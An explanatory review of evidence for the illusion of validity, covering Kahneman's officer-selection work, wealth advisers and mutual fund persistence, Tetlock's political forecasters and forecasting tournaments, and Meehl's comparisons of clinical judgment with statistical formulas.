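# Evidence for the illusion of validity among investors, interviewers and clinical experts

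## What the illusion of validity is and how it is tested

The illusion of validity is confidence in a judgment or prediction that its accuracy does not justify. "Validity" here is a psychological term for how well a score or judgment predicts an outcome. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the phrase "illusion of validity" for something he noticed in himself during his national service in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He and his collaborator Amos Tversky published the idea in 1973, and researchers have since looked for the illusion among people who predict for a living, such as fund managers, political analysts, clinical psychologists and recruiters.

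### The log and the wall

Kahneman (2011), in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, described the work that gave him the idea of the illusion of validity. He had a psychology degree and had spent a year as an infantry officer, and one of his duties was to help assess candidates for officer training using methods from the wartime British Army. In one exercise, eight strangers wearing numbers instead of insignia had to carry a long log to a wall about six feet high and all get over it with the log. The log could not touch the ground or the wall, and the men could not touch the wall. If any of this happened, the group had to admit it and start again.

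Kahneman and a colleague watched and noted who took charge, who tried to lead and failed, and who stopped working hard after the others rejected his idea. After several such tests, they discussed each man, graded his leadership and decided who could go on to officer training. They found this easy. The man who rallied a tired group and got it over the wall had clearly led, and they expected him to lead just as well in officer training and in combat.

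Every few months, Kahneman and his colleagues compared their grades with the judgments of the commanders at the officer-training school. Their forecasts beat blind guessing, "but not by much." They were downcast for a while, but when the next candidates took the log-lifting test, their true natures seemed as clear as ever. As Kahneman remembered it, the bad results didn't change how he and his colleagues evaluated candidates and barely reduced their confidence. This reminded him of a visual illusion, which still looks right to a person who knows it is false.

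This is a recollection from more than fifty years later, and it includes no ratings of confidence. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) provides a firmer record of similar work. It reports data from the army's Officer Selection Board, where experienced officers predicted the final school grade of each successful candidate. Across more than 200 cases, the predicted grades had almost exactly the same distribution as the real ones, except that the judges predicted too few failures. Yet all the judges knew of research that found a correlation of only about .20 to .40 between such predictions and later performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

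The judges' predictions had the same distribution as the outcomes, which is an error because predictions should vary as widely as outcomes only when they are always right. If impressions correlate with outcomes at r, the best forecast (in the standard linear model) is only r times as far from the average as the impression, measured in standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4, a candidate whose impression on the board was two standard deviations above average should have received a forecast 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations above the average grade.

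### Three claims that need different evidence

People use the phrase "illusion of validity" for at least three claims. One is that the experts' accuracy is low, which a researcher can show with only the predictions and the outcomes. But low accuracy is not an illusion if the person knows about it, as when someone guesses coin tosses and expects to be right half the time.

Another claim is that confidence exceeds accuracy. Testing this requires a measure of confidence that a researcher can compare with results, such as stated probabilities or predictions as extreme as the board's grades. The most ambitious claim is that confidence persists after bad feedback. Testing that properly requires measuring confidence before and after people learn how they have done.

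For officer selection, the school's reports support the claim of low accuracy, and the spread of the predicted grades supports the claim of excess confidence. The evidence that this confidence outlasted the feedback is mostly Kahneman's memory, though the board's judges knew the research and still predicted extreme grades, which is suggestive. Much of the famous evidence also relies on informal accounts of confidence. Kahneman's own analysis of some 25 wealth advisers, for example, measured their results but judged their confidence from conversation.

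### Correlation, calibration and discrimination

Most studies of experts report accuracy as a correlation, and correlations are hard to picture. It helps to turn them into a bet. Take two people at random, look at who scored higher on the predictor, and bet that this person will also do better on the outcome. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the difference between the two people's predictor scores and the difference between their outcomes also correlate at r, and the chance that the differences point the same way is

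1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The bet wins 50% of the time at r = 0, 56% at r = .19 and 64% at r = .42. Correlations of this size can be useful to an organisation that makes thousands of choices, but the outcome for a single pair of candidates still depends heavily on chance.

Kahneman later called the officer forecasts "negligible", while the 1973 paper called a validity of .20 to .40 "moderate". By the formula, a validity in that range would win the bet 56% to 63% of the time. "Better than blind guesses, but not by much" describes the lower end fairly but is harsh for the upper end. The forecasts may also have been somewhat better than the feedback suggested. The school could grade only the men the board had let in, and a correlation usually shrinks when it is measured only in a selected, less varied group (range restriction).

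However, a correlation does not measure confidence. If a forecaster adds 20 percentage points to every probability, the correlation with the outcomes stays the same. Researchers therefore test for overconfidence by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose an analyst makes 100 forecasts at 90% and 70 of them come true. With good calibration, about 90 would have come true, so the analyst is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the events were independent and each had a 90% chance, the count would typically be within about three of 90.

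A well-calibrated forecaster can still lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. If it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly but be badly underconfident, by giving 60% to every event that happens and 40% to every event that does not. An expert can therefore lack skill without being overconfident, or have real skill and still overstate it.

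### Why consistent evidence feels like good evidence

Kahneman and Tversky explained the illusion through what they called representativeness. People predict the outcome that most resembles the evidence, and their confidence depends on how much better that outcome fits than the alternatives. They hardly consider how reliable the evidence is.

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known demonstration used a short character sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, unsociable student with a taste for science fiction. They asked 114 psychology graduate students to rank nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The rankings correlated .97 with another group's rankings of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field. More than 95% of the graduate students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a third group estimated that humanities and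 education together had about three times as many students. The graduate students relied on the sketch even though it supposedly came from projective personality tests, whose predictions they expected to be right only 23% of the time.

A follow-up experiment came closer to measuring the illusion. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that students like them got such predictions right about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. When asked how likely their own first choice was to be correct, the groups gave average answers of 70% and 56%. Both estimates were well above the rate the group had just heard, and the second was about double. The lower rate did reduce confidence by 14 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such information has no effect, but it didn't move the predictions any closer to the base rates. Since the participants heard about other people's accuracy and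 never saw their own results, this is only a partial test of whether people stay confident after feedback.

The most important part of the theory for professionals concerns consistency. A student with two B grades seems easier to predict than one with an A and a C, even though the expected error is the same for both in the standard linear model. Consistent profiles are most common when the pieces of evidence correlate with one another, and correlated evidence is partly redundant.

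The arithmetic is simple for two tests that predict grades equally well. If each has validity v and they correlate ρ with each other, the best combination of the two correlates R with the outcome, where

R² = 2v²/(1 + ρ).

Suppose two tests each have a validity of v = .4. If they are uncorrelated, R² = .32 and R = .57. If they correlate .8, R² falls to .18 and R to .42, barely above the .40 for either test alone. In the bet between two students, choosing by one test wins 63% of the time. Adding a redundant second test raises that to 64%, and adding an independent one raises it to 69%. Yet the redundant pair will look more convincing, because its scores nearly always seem to confirm each other. The gap between a student's two scores has a standard deviation of only 0.63 for the correlated tests, compared with 1.41 for the uncorrelated ones.

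Kahneman and Tversky tested for the illusion of validity by asking participants to predict students' grade point averages from two pairs of aptitude tests, one correlated and the other not. They told participants that all the tests predicted college performance equally well, yet participants were more confident with the correlated pair across the whole range of predicted grades (t = 4.80, df = 129). Agreement between two tests is often a reasonable sign that both are reliable, but it did not justify the extra confidence here, because participants already knew how the tests compared as predictors, and any unreliability would have affected that comparison.

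In the experiment, participants were more confident where their accuracy should have been lower. It does not show that their confidence was too high in absolute terms, because it involved no real outcomes. The participants were also not professionals, and most of the paper's volunteers were recruited through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon. The finding could plausibly extend to a selection board, since two observers who discuss the same hour on the same obstacle field have highly redundant evidence, and Kahneman recalled being "completely confident" when their observations converged. However, nobody measured how redundant that evidence was.

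The 1973 experiments have been directly tested less than their fame would suggest. Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, plan to repeat all seven studies with 800 participants, but the results in that version are simulated placeholders and are not evidence for or against the original findings. The *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609*, part of the project's peer review, classes the first two studies as conceptual replications and the other five as close ones. The team knew of no earlier attempt to replicate all seven together, and much of the literature had focused on one study, in which people judge whether a man is an engineer or a lawyer.

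In *Reply to 2nd RNR decision letter reviews #609*, reviewer Peter White raised the problem that explicit ratings of confidence are open to response biases. Even a successful replication would not resolve this, because the same biases could produce the same result twice. For now, the evidence for the effect of redundant evidence comes mainly from one experiment with a clear result. The broader link between consistency and confidence has somewhat more support, including a 1966 study by Paul Slovic, cited by Kahneman and Tversky, in which inconsistent information lowered people's confidence.

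### When intuition deserves trust

Expert intuition does sometimes work, and one of the better accounts of when it does is Kahneman and Gary Klein's 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had come to the subject through officer selection and Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinicians and statistical formulas. They reported that they had expected to disagree but mostly had not, and they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition.

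The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what is happening or about to happen. Experts can use these cues without being able to name them. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Careful questioning revealed a set of cues, some new to the medical literature. An environment can also be regular when outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but good bets pay off over time and players can learn to recognise them.

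The expert must also have had enough opportunity to learn those regularities, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein borrowed the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

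A professional may meet both conditions for one task but not for another. Auditors, for example, can be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman considered this "fractionated expertise" one source of the illusion of validity, because people get ample feedback on the short-term tasks they do well but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgments. The confidence they earn on the short-term tasks can carry over to the long-term judgments.

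The obstacle field fits the account only in part. The observers got feedback and a steady supply of new candidates to practise on, but they had no strong regularity to learn, because who emerged as a leader depended largely on accidents such as who was standing near the wall. This explains why their forecasts stayed poor, but not why they stayed confident when a few rounds of bad results should have taught them caution. To explain the confidence, Kahneman and Klein went back to the 1973 explanation that confidence often follows the internal consistency of the information rather than its quality, and that a correct intuition feels no different from a faulty one.

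In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. These conditions are hard to specify beforehand. Kahneman and Klein conceded that it is not always easy to tell how regular an environment is, and they inferred that long-term political forecasting was impossible partly from the fact that experts had failed at it. If the experts' failure is used as evidence that the task was impossible, the impossibility cannot also explain the failure. A fairer test needs separate evidence of how predictable the outcome was, such as the accuracy of a statistical formula that uses the same information as the expert.

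## Track records of investors and political forecasters

Researchers can test investors' skill without knowing how predictable the market is. If some investors are more skilled than others, those who do well in one year should tend to do well in the next, a pattern called persistence. If luck accounts for all the differences in their results, one year's ranking will not help predict the next.

### Some 25 wealth advisers

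Kahneman tested whether advisers' results were consistent from year to year at a firm that gave financial advice to very wealthy clients. The firm gave him a spreadsheet with the yearly investment results of about 25 advisers over eight years. Those results largely determined the advisers' bonuses. He ranked the advisers in each year and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of years. The 28 correlations averaged .01.

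The evening before his talk, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler had dinner with some of the firm's top executives and asked them to guess the correlation. The executives gave answers such as "not very high," but none expected zero. When they heard the result, they did not dispute it and calmly went on with their dinner. The advisers reacted just as blandly the next morning. An executive who drove Kahneman to the airport told him, a little defensively, "I have done very well for the firm," and added that no one could take that away from him, though Kahneman privately thought his analysis had done so.

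The result is weaker evidence than it sounds because Kahneman never published the data and the sample was small. Without the data, nobody else can check how the firm measured performance or whether it adjusted for risk. If 25 advisers do not differ in skill, the correlation between two yearly rankings has a standard deviation of 1/√24, or about .20. The average of 28 such correlations has a standard error of about .04, so an average of .01 is compatible with a true yearly correlation from zero to about .09.

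Suppose the true correlation was .08. In the bet from the previous section, the adviser with the better result this year would win again next year only 53% of the time. But luck tends to cancel out over the years and skill does not. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if the results of any two years correlate at r, the average of k years has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If advisers' results in any two single years correlate at .08, their eight-year averages have a reliability of .41. If their skills stayed the same, their averages over two separate eight-year periods should therefore correlate at about .41. At that correlation, a bet that the adviser with the better average in the first period will also do better in the second would win 63% of the time. Kahneman's test could therefore easily have missed differences in skill large enough to matter to a client.

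A correlation of .08 between one year's investment results and the next is realistic. In an analysis of 1,034 mutual funds reported by CBS News, the finance professor Bradford Cornell attributed 92% of the variation in a year's performance to random noise. If the other 8% reflects stable skill, the correlation between years would be .08. Kahneman's complaint that the firm rewarded luck as if it were skill would still hold, because a bonus based on one year's results would depend mostly on luck.

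Rankings also show only differences in skill. If all 25 advisers were equally skilled, the correlation would be zero whether they were brilliant or hopeless, so finding out which requires comparing their results with the market. The executive may have been right that he had done well for the firm, since the spreadsheet covered only investment results.

### Whether good funds stay good

There is far more data on mutual funds. S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes a yearly scorecard on whether actively managed US funds sustain their performance. The company has an interest in the result because it licenses its indices to passive funds. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues grouped funds by the size of the companies they invest in, took the top half of each group in one year, and counted how many funds stayed in the top half in every following year.

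| Funds | Top half of 2023, still there in 2024 and 2025 | Top half of 2021, still there in every year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All domestic | 49.4% | 7.9% |
| Large-cap | 49.4% | 4.5% |
| Mid-cap | 32.3% | 8.2% |
| Small-cap | 32.9% | 9.8% |
| Multi-cap | 43.9% | 6.6% |
| Expected by chance | 25% | 6.25% |

Ganti and colleagues emphasise that 4.5% of large-cap funds lasted five years, and take this as evidence that outperformance tends to come from luck. However, it is the only figure in the table that is below chance. They also report that no large-cap fund stayed in the top quarter for all five years, but by chance we would expect fewer than one of the 164 funds that started there to do so.

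The figures above chance aren't good evidence of skill either, because funds with similar holdings rise and fall together. Of the small-cap funds in the top half for the five years to December 2020, 15% were in the top half for the next five years and 58% were in the bottom half. The rest closed, merged or changed style. Of the funds that started in the bottom half, 49% moved to the top half and 11% stayed there. If each fund's luck were independent, funds would be about as likely to switch halves as to stay. More likely, one style of investing went out of favour and another came in. Similarly, a style that stays in favour for three years can make a group of funds look skilled.

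Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, compared funds with passive portfolios of a similar style. Economists call the difference in average return alpha. From 1984 to 2006, the money invested in active US stock funds earned about 1% a year less than such portfolios, roughly what the funds charged.

To separate luck from skill, Fama and French simulated 10,000 histories in which every fund's true alpha was zero, then compared the spread of simulated results with the spread of real ones. In returns after costs, they found little evidence of funds skilled enough to cover their costs. Before expenses, the real results had more extreme winners and losers than luck alone would produce. The best fit was a standard deviation in true alpha of about 1.25 percentage points a year, which means about 16% of funds had enough skill to beat their benchmark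 by more than 1.25 points a year before expenses.

Yearly rankings would barely reflect this amount of skill. If luck made a fund's yearly results vary with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, for example, the correlation between years would again be only .08. Fama and French similarly criticize persistence tests, which they think sort funds into winners and losers largely on noise.

Fama and French's test of fund managers' skill was probably too strict. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) showed that the test's simulations often gave funds with short histories even fewer months of data than they really had. Such small samples produce extreme results by chance, which makes real success look less remarkable. An earlier method, by Kosowski and colleagues, found skill too easily. When Harvey and Liu corrected the flaw, the evidence that some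 funds beat the market after fees was stronger than Fama and French had found but weaker than Kosowski and colleagues had. Kahneman called the evidence against most fund managers "conclusive", which is fair if the claim is that few earn back their fees but too strong if it is that they have no skill.

### How investors' money can hide skill

Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, argue that a fund's returns do not measure its manager's skill. Investors move money into successful funds, and larger sums are harder to invest well. Money keeps arriving until the fund no longer beats the alternatives, so a highly skilled manager can end up with ordinary returns on a very large fund.

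They therefore measure skill by the money a fund extracts from the market, which is its return above the benchmark before fees, multiplied by its size. Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years he beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million, so the fund extracted less than $1 million a month. In his last five years he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund's assets grew to over $10 billion and it extracted over $20 million a month. Someone who looked only at the fall in his returns could conclude that his early success was luck.

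Berk and van Binsbergen applied this measure to about 6,000 funds between 1977 and 2011. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and the 10% of funds with the strongest records continued to add the most value for up to ten years. But a minority of successful funds that manage most of the money account for much of that average. The median fund lost about $20,000 a month, and only 43% of funds added any value.

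If this argument is right, a zero correlation between yearly returns is compatible with large differences in skill. It probably doesn't explain the wealth advisers' results, because clients would have had to move their money quickly enough to cancel differences between advisers within about a year. If clients had done that, returns would have been an even worse basis for bonuses.

Fama and French reject most of the predictions of the theory behind the argument. That theory implies that investors should earn an alpha of zero after fees. Much of the disagreement is about which benchmark to use. Berk and van Binsbergen compare funds with the index funds that Vanguard sold at the time and find an average alpha after fees of about zero. They object that style portfolios like Fama and French's include strategies that investors could not yet buy as index funds.

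The industry also objects to the benchmarks. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) announces a study that its council of active managers supported. The study argues that S&P's other main scorecard, which compares funds with S&P's indices, "consistently and substantially" understates how well active funds do. This dispute concerns the average fund's performance and doesn't affect whether the same funds keep outperforming.

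### Reading confidence from trades

None of these fund studies measured what managers believed about their own skill. In *Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (1999), Odean inferred private investors' confidence from their trading in 10,000 accounts at a discount brokerage between 1987 and 1993. Private investors' trades are a better guide to their beliefs than professionals' trades are, because a professional may trade just to show an employer that he is doing something.

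Selling one stock and buying another cost these investors about 5.9% on an average trade, though less on large ones. Switching stocks to earn more therefore made sense only if they expected the new stock to beat the old one by about six percentage points. Over the following year, the stocks they bought returned 5.7% on average, 3.3 points less than the 9.0% returned by the stocks they sold, even before trading costs.

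People also sell stocks to raise cash, reduce risk or lower their taxes. Odean therefore looked separately at investors who sold an entire holding at a profit and bought stock in a company of similar or smaller size within three weeks. The gap grew to 5.8 points. He also ran 1,000 simulations that replaced each stock with a random one of similar size and valuation, and a gap this large almost never appeared.

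If investors only overrated worthless information, the stocks they bought would do about as well as the ones they sold, and they would lose only the trading costs. Odean found that the stocks his investors bought did worse than the ones they sold, and concluded that they were also misreading information that had some value. This is good evidence of unjustified confidence among amateurs, but it doesn't extend to professionals, who Kahneman pointed out were generally on the other side of the trades.

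### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured professionals' confidence directly by asking them for probabilities. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Others put the total at around 80,000, most likely because they count each prediction's three probabilities separately.

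Collins summarises the design in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The project ran for almost 20 years, and the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each one was, and Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination.

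The experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving all three outcomes an equal chance, and they did no better in their own fields than outside them. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Simple rules that projected the recent past into the future beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. The models' success shows that the outcomes were partly predictable, so the experts' poor results can't be fully explained by the task being impossible.

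The comparison with chance is harder to interpret, because overconfidence can make a knowledgeable person score worse than someone who is guessing. Later tournaments used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the results, counting 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. Giving each of three outcomes a one-third chance always scores .67. An expert who always gives 80% to one outcome and 10% to each of the others, and whose favourite happens 55% of the time, knows more than someone who is guessing but scores .69 on average. If the expert had said 55% and split the rest evenly, the average would have been .60.

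Collins reports an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that Tetlock made things easier for a guesser by asking hard questions with only a few sensible answers, leaving out absurd options such as GDP growing by a million per cent. Experts may know much that a guesser doesn't, but they get no credit for it if the questions leave out everything on which they agree. Collins thinks the argument has some merit but considers simple extrapolation a fairer baseline, and the experts lost to that as well.

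Tetlock and colleagues later noted that the 2005 study was not designed to bring out the experts' best performance. It had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. The experts may have given many of their answers without much thought. This could explain poor accuracy, but people who answer carelessly should also be less confident.

The experts' style of thinking predicted accuracy better than their credentials did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones and are more willing to change their minds. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their earlier probabilities required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. But open-mindedness also led foxes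 to assign too much probability to detailed scenarios. When Tetlock split a question about the break-up of Canada into many such scenarios, the experts' probabilities added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%.

The study also has some evidence on how confidence survives feedback. Experts with a strong preference for firm answers were especially likely to exaggerate how far they had beaten chance on long-range questions in their own field, and to resist admitting mistakes. Hedgehogs who had been wrong often said that their prediction had nearly come true, but rarely made this excuse for anyone else. By the end, some experts who had started confident in their forecasts sounded sceptical about forecasting in general. The results had apparently made them doubt the test more than their own views.

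### What forecasting tournaments changed

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Tetlock, won. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. On average, the forecasters gave a 65.4% chance to the outcome they considered most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by about two percentage points, although the paper's abstract rounds this up to 3%.

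More than half of this average gap of two points appears to come from forecasts made with complete certainty. Forecasters gave a probability of 100% in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true. Anyone who relies on the most confident forecasts can therefore face a much larger error than the average.

Moore and colleagues suggest that Tetlock's earlier experts did worse because they lacked training, practice, rewards for accuracy, and quick, clear feedback. The project randomly assigned people to receive an hour of probability training or none, and to work alone or in teams. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, trained people working alone by 2.0 points, and people in trained teams by 0.7 points.

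Training clearly helped, but even the untrained people who worked alone were only slightly overconfident, so something else must explain most of the difference from the 2005 study. They received regular scores and a public ranking, and the website made them divide 100% among all the possible outcomes, any of which could have helped. However, people with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as people with one, which is some evidence against the idea that they learned calibration from feedback.

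The questions and the people also differed. The tournament's questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could update their answers as the deadline approached. Good calibration over a few months doesn't show that anyone can judge the next five or ten years. The forecasters were volunteers with little professional reputation at stake, although most had a graduate degree. Nobody gave both groups the same questions, so it is hard to say which differences mattered. Among both the experts and the volunteers, how expert people considered themselves on a question had little to do with how accurate they were.

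The tournament also repeated Kahneman's test of persistence, with a very different result. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, put the top 2% of first-year forecasters (60 people) in elite teams for the second year. These teams beat every other group by a wide margin, when they should have fallen back towards the average if luck had put them on top. Their average Brier score in the first week of a question was .25, while ordinary trained teams were still at .28 some weeks later.

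The superforecasters' success in their second year is strong evidence that forecasting skill can last, but the study's design makes it hard to say how much of that success came from skill they already had. Working with other top forecasters and being called "superforecasters" may each have improved their results enough to hide some regression to the mean. Tetlock and colleagues planned experiments to test how well the best forecasters would do without that label, and how well ordinary ones would do if they were called "late bloomers".

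## Clinicians compared with statistical formulas

If a statistical formula predicts the same cases better than experts do, without any extra information, the experts missed or misused some of the information they had. Simple extrapolation beat Tetlock's political experts in this way, but psychologists and sociologists had been making similar comparisons since the 1920s. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

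### Meehl's question and the rules of a fair test

Meehl asked how people should combine information once they have it. In clinical judgment, someone weighs the information in their head. Psychologists use the term for the judgments of parole boards and admissions committees as well as doctors. Mechanical prediction combines the information by a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table. Either method can use any kind of information. A nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn can go into an equation, and a psychologist can interpret a test score by intuition. So if a formula predicts more accurately than a clinician, that doesn't mean that tests are better than interviews, or that nobody needs to see the patient.

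Grove and Meehl (1996) argue in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that clinicians can't simply use both judgment and a formula, because the two often give different predictions for the same person. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject him.

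In a fair comparison, clinicians and formulas must predict the same cases, because otherwise one may get easier cases. In a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, prison psychiatrists left many cases undecided, while a simple count of 21 factors produced a prediction for every prisoner. Clinicians and formulas should also have the same information. If researchers choose a formula's weights to fit one group, they should test it on another, because the weights will partly reflect chance patterns in the first. With ten worthless predictors and 51 cases, a fitted equation will on average appear to explain 10/50, or 20%, of the variation in the outcome. That corresponds to a correlation of about .45, but the equation would be useless for predicting new cases.

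Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, acknowledged that researchers often broke the rule that clinicians and formulas should have equal information, usually by giving the clinicians everything that went into the formula and more. This makes the result more convincing when the formula wins, but harder to interpret when the clinicians win, because the formula might have won if it had used the same facts.

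### From 20 studies to 136

One of Meehl's examples was a study by Theodore Sarbin, in which counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. A clerk also made predictions, using an equation with only two variables, high-school rank and a college aptitude score. The counsellors had both of these, several other test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions correlated .35 with the men's grades and .69 with the women's, compared with .45 and .70 for the equation. Grove and Meehl later called the difference for men significant, but Meehl had written in 1954 that it was not. With only 73 men, a gap of .10 could easily be due to chance.

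A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia found a much larger gap between formula and clinicians. It used a 30-item scale. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, and the researcher chose the weights by judgment. Grove and Meehl's figures for each type of outcome imply that the scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. The staff also decided in meetings how well each treatment had worked, which should have helped their own forecasts.

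Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's conclusion. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict he was, and in all but one the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more so. The exception later turned out to rest on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. But Meehl thought a sweeping generalisation was premature. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and researchers had not tested some of the formulas on new cases. He also knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, including one described only as a Bavarian physician.

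In 2000, Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies, which Grove and Meehl had previewed earlier. They counted one method as clearly more accurate if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of .50 and .57. By this standard, the formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference, and the formulas' advantage was larger when the clinicians had interview data.

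Formulas did as well as clinicians or better in 94% of the studies, but about half of those results were ties. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it usually costs less. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a method, but less reasonable as evidence of an illusion, because clinicians who tie with a formula are just as accurate as it is. However, clinicians had more information in most of the studies, so even the ties somewhat overstate their skill. If the two methods were equally good, the clear wins should have split about evenly, but formulas won 63 and clinicians won 8.

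The eight studies in which clinicians outperformed formulas had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but did not. They attributed the eight results to chance and to clinicians having more information than the formulas.

In a second meta-analysis, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research and concluded that formulas were somewhat more accurate than practitioners. In their most stringent sample, of 48 comparisons, formulas were 13% more accurate. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so the second is better seen as a check on the first than as independent confirmation.

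### Why a copy of the expert can beat the expert

Clinicians are inconsistent and may judge identical cases differently on different days, whereas an equation always gives identical cases the same answer. To see how much this matters, psychologists split a person's judgments into a part that follows a weighted sum of the information, a random part, and a consistent part that the sum doesn't capture, which would include any intuition about patterns. Dawes and colleagues report that only the weighted sum tends to correlate with outcomes.

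This has an odd consequence. A researcher can take an expert's past judgments, find the weights that best reproduce them, and use the resulting equation in place of the expert. If only the weighted sum carries any information, then

expert's validity = equation's validity × correlation between equation and expert.

If an equation that models an expert's judgments has a validity of .40 and correlates .80 with those judgments, the expert's own validity is only .32. The equation reproduces the expert's policy, including any mistakes in it, but not the expert's inconsistency.

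A formula can also have better weights than the expert, because a statistician can estimate them from outcomes. But the exact weights often matter little. If two predictors correlate .5 with each other and the ideal formula weights one twice as heavily as the other, a formula that weights them equally will correlate .98 with the ideal one. Inconsistency is therefore a more likely reason than bad weights for experts doing worse than formulas, although in Grove and Meehl's data, formulas with carefully fitted weights did better than simple sums.

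Experts may therefore notice the right things and then combine them badly. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal. They rated nine features of each slide and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but scores from a formula that combined the nine feature ratings were modestly related to survival.

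### The broken leg and other objections

Meehl raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. In his example, an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher then learns that the professor has just broken his leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be foolish to stick with the equation. Each such fact is too rare to include in a formula, but there may be enough different ones to affect many patients.

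Grove and Meehl reply that when a prediction is yes or no, the clinician and the formula do equally well on every case where they agree. The clinician can therefore be more accurate overall only by being right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. Since clinicians generally aren't more accurate, Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians are usually wrong when they depart from the formula.

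This conclusion is too strong. In the many studies that ended in a tie, the disagreements must have come out roughly even. Grove and Meehl also concede that some disagreements come from a decisive fact and others from inconsistency. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree about 20 patients in 100. In five cases the clinician has spotted a decisive fact and is right four times. In the other 15 the clinician is being inconsistent and is right five times. The formula wins by 11 to 9, but if the clinician followed it everywhere except in those five cases, the clinician would beat it by three patients in 100. Grove and Meehl called this issue very important and knew of no study that had addressed it.

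They did have a good argument against relying on such exceptions. A hip cast is easy to see, and everyone knows it keeps people at home. A parole board that thinks it has found a special circumstance can seldom be as sure that the circumstance is real or what effect it will have.

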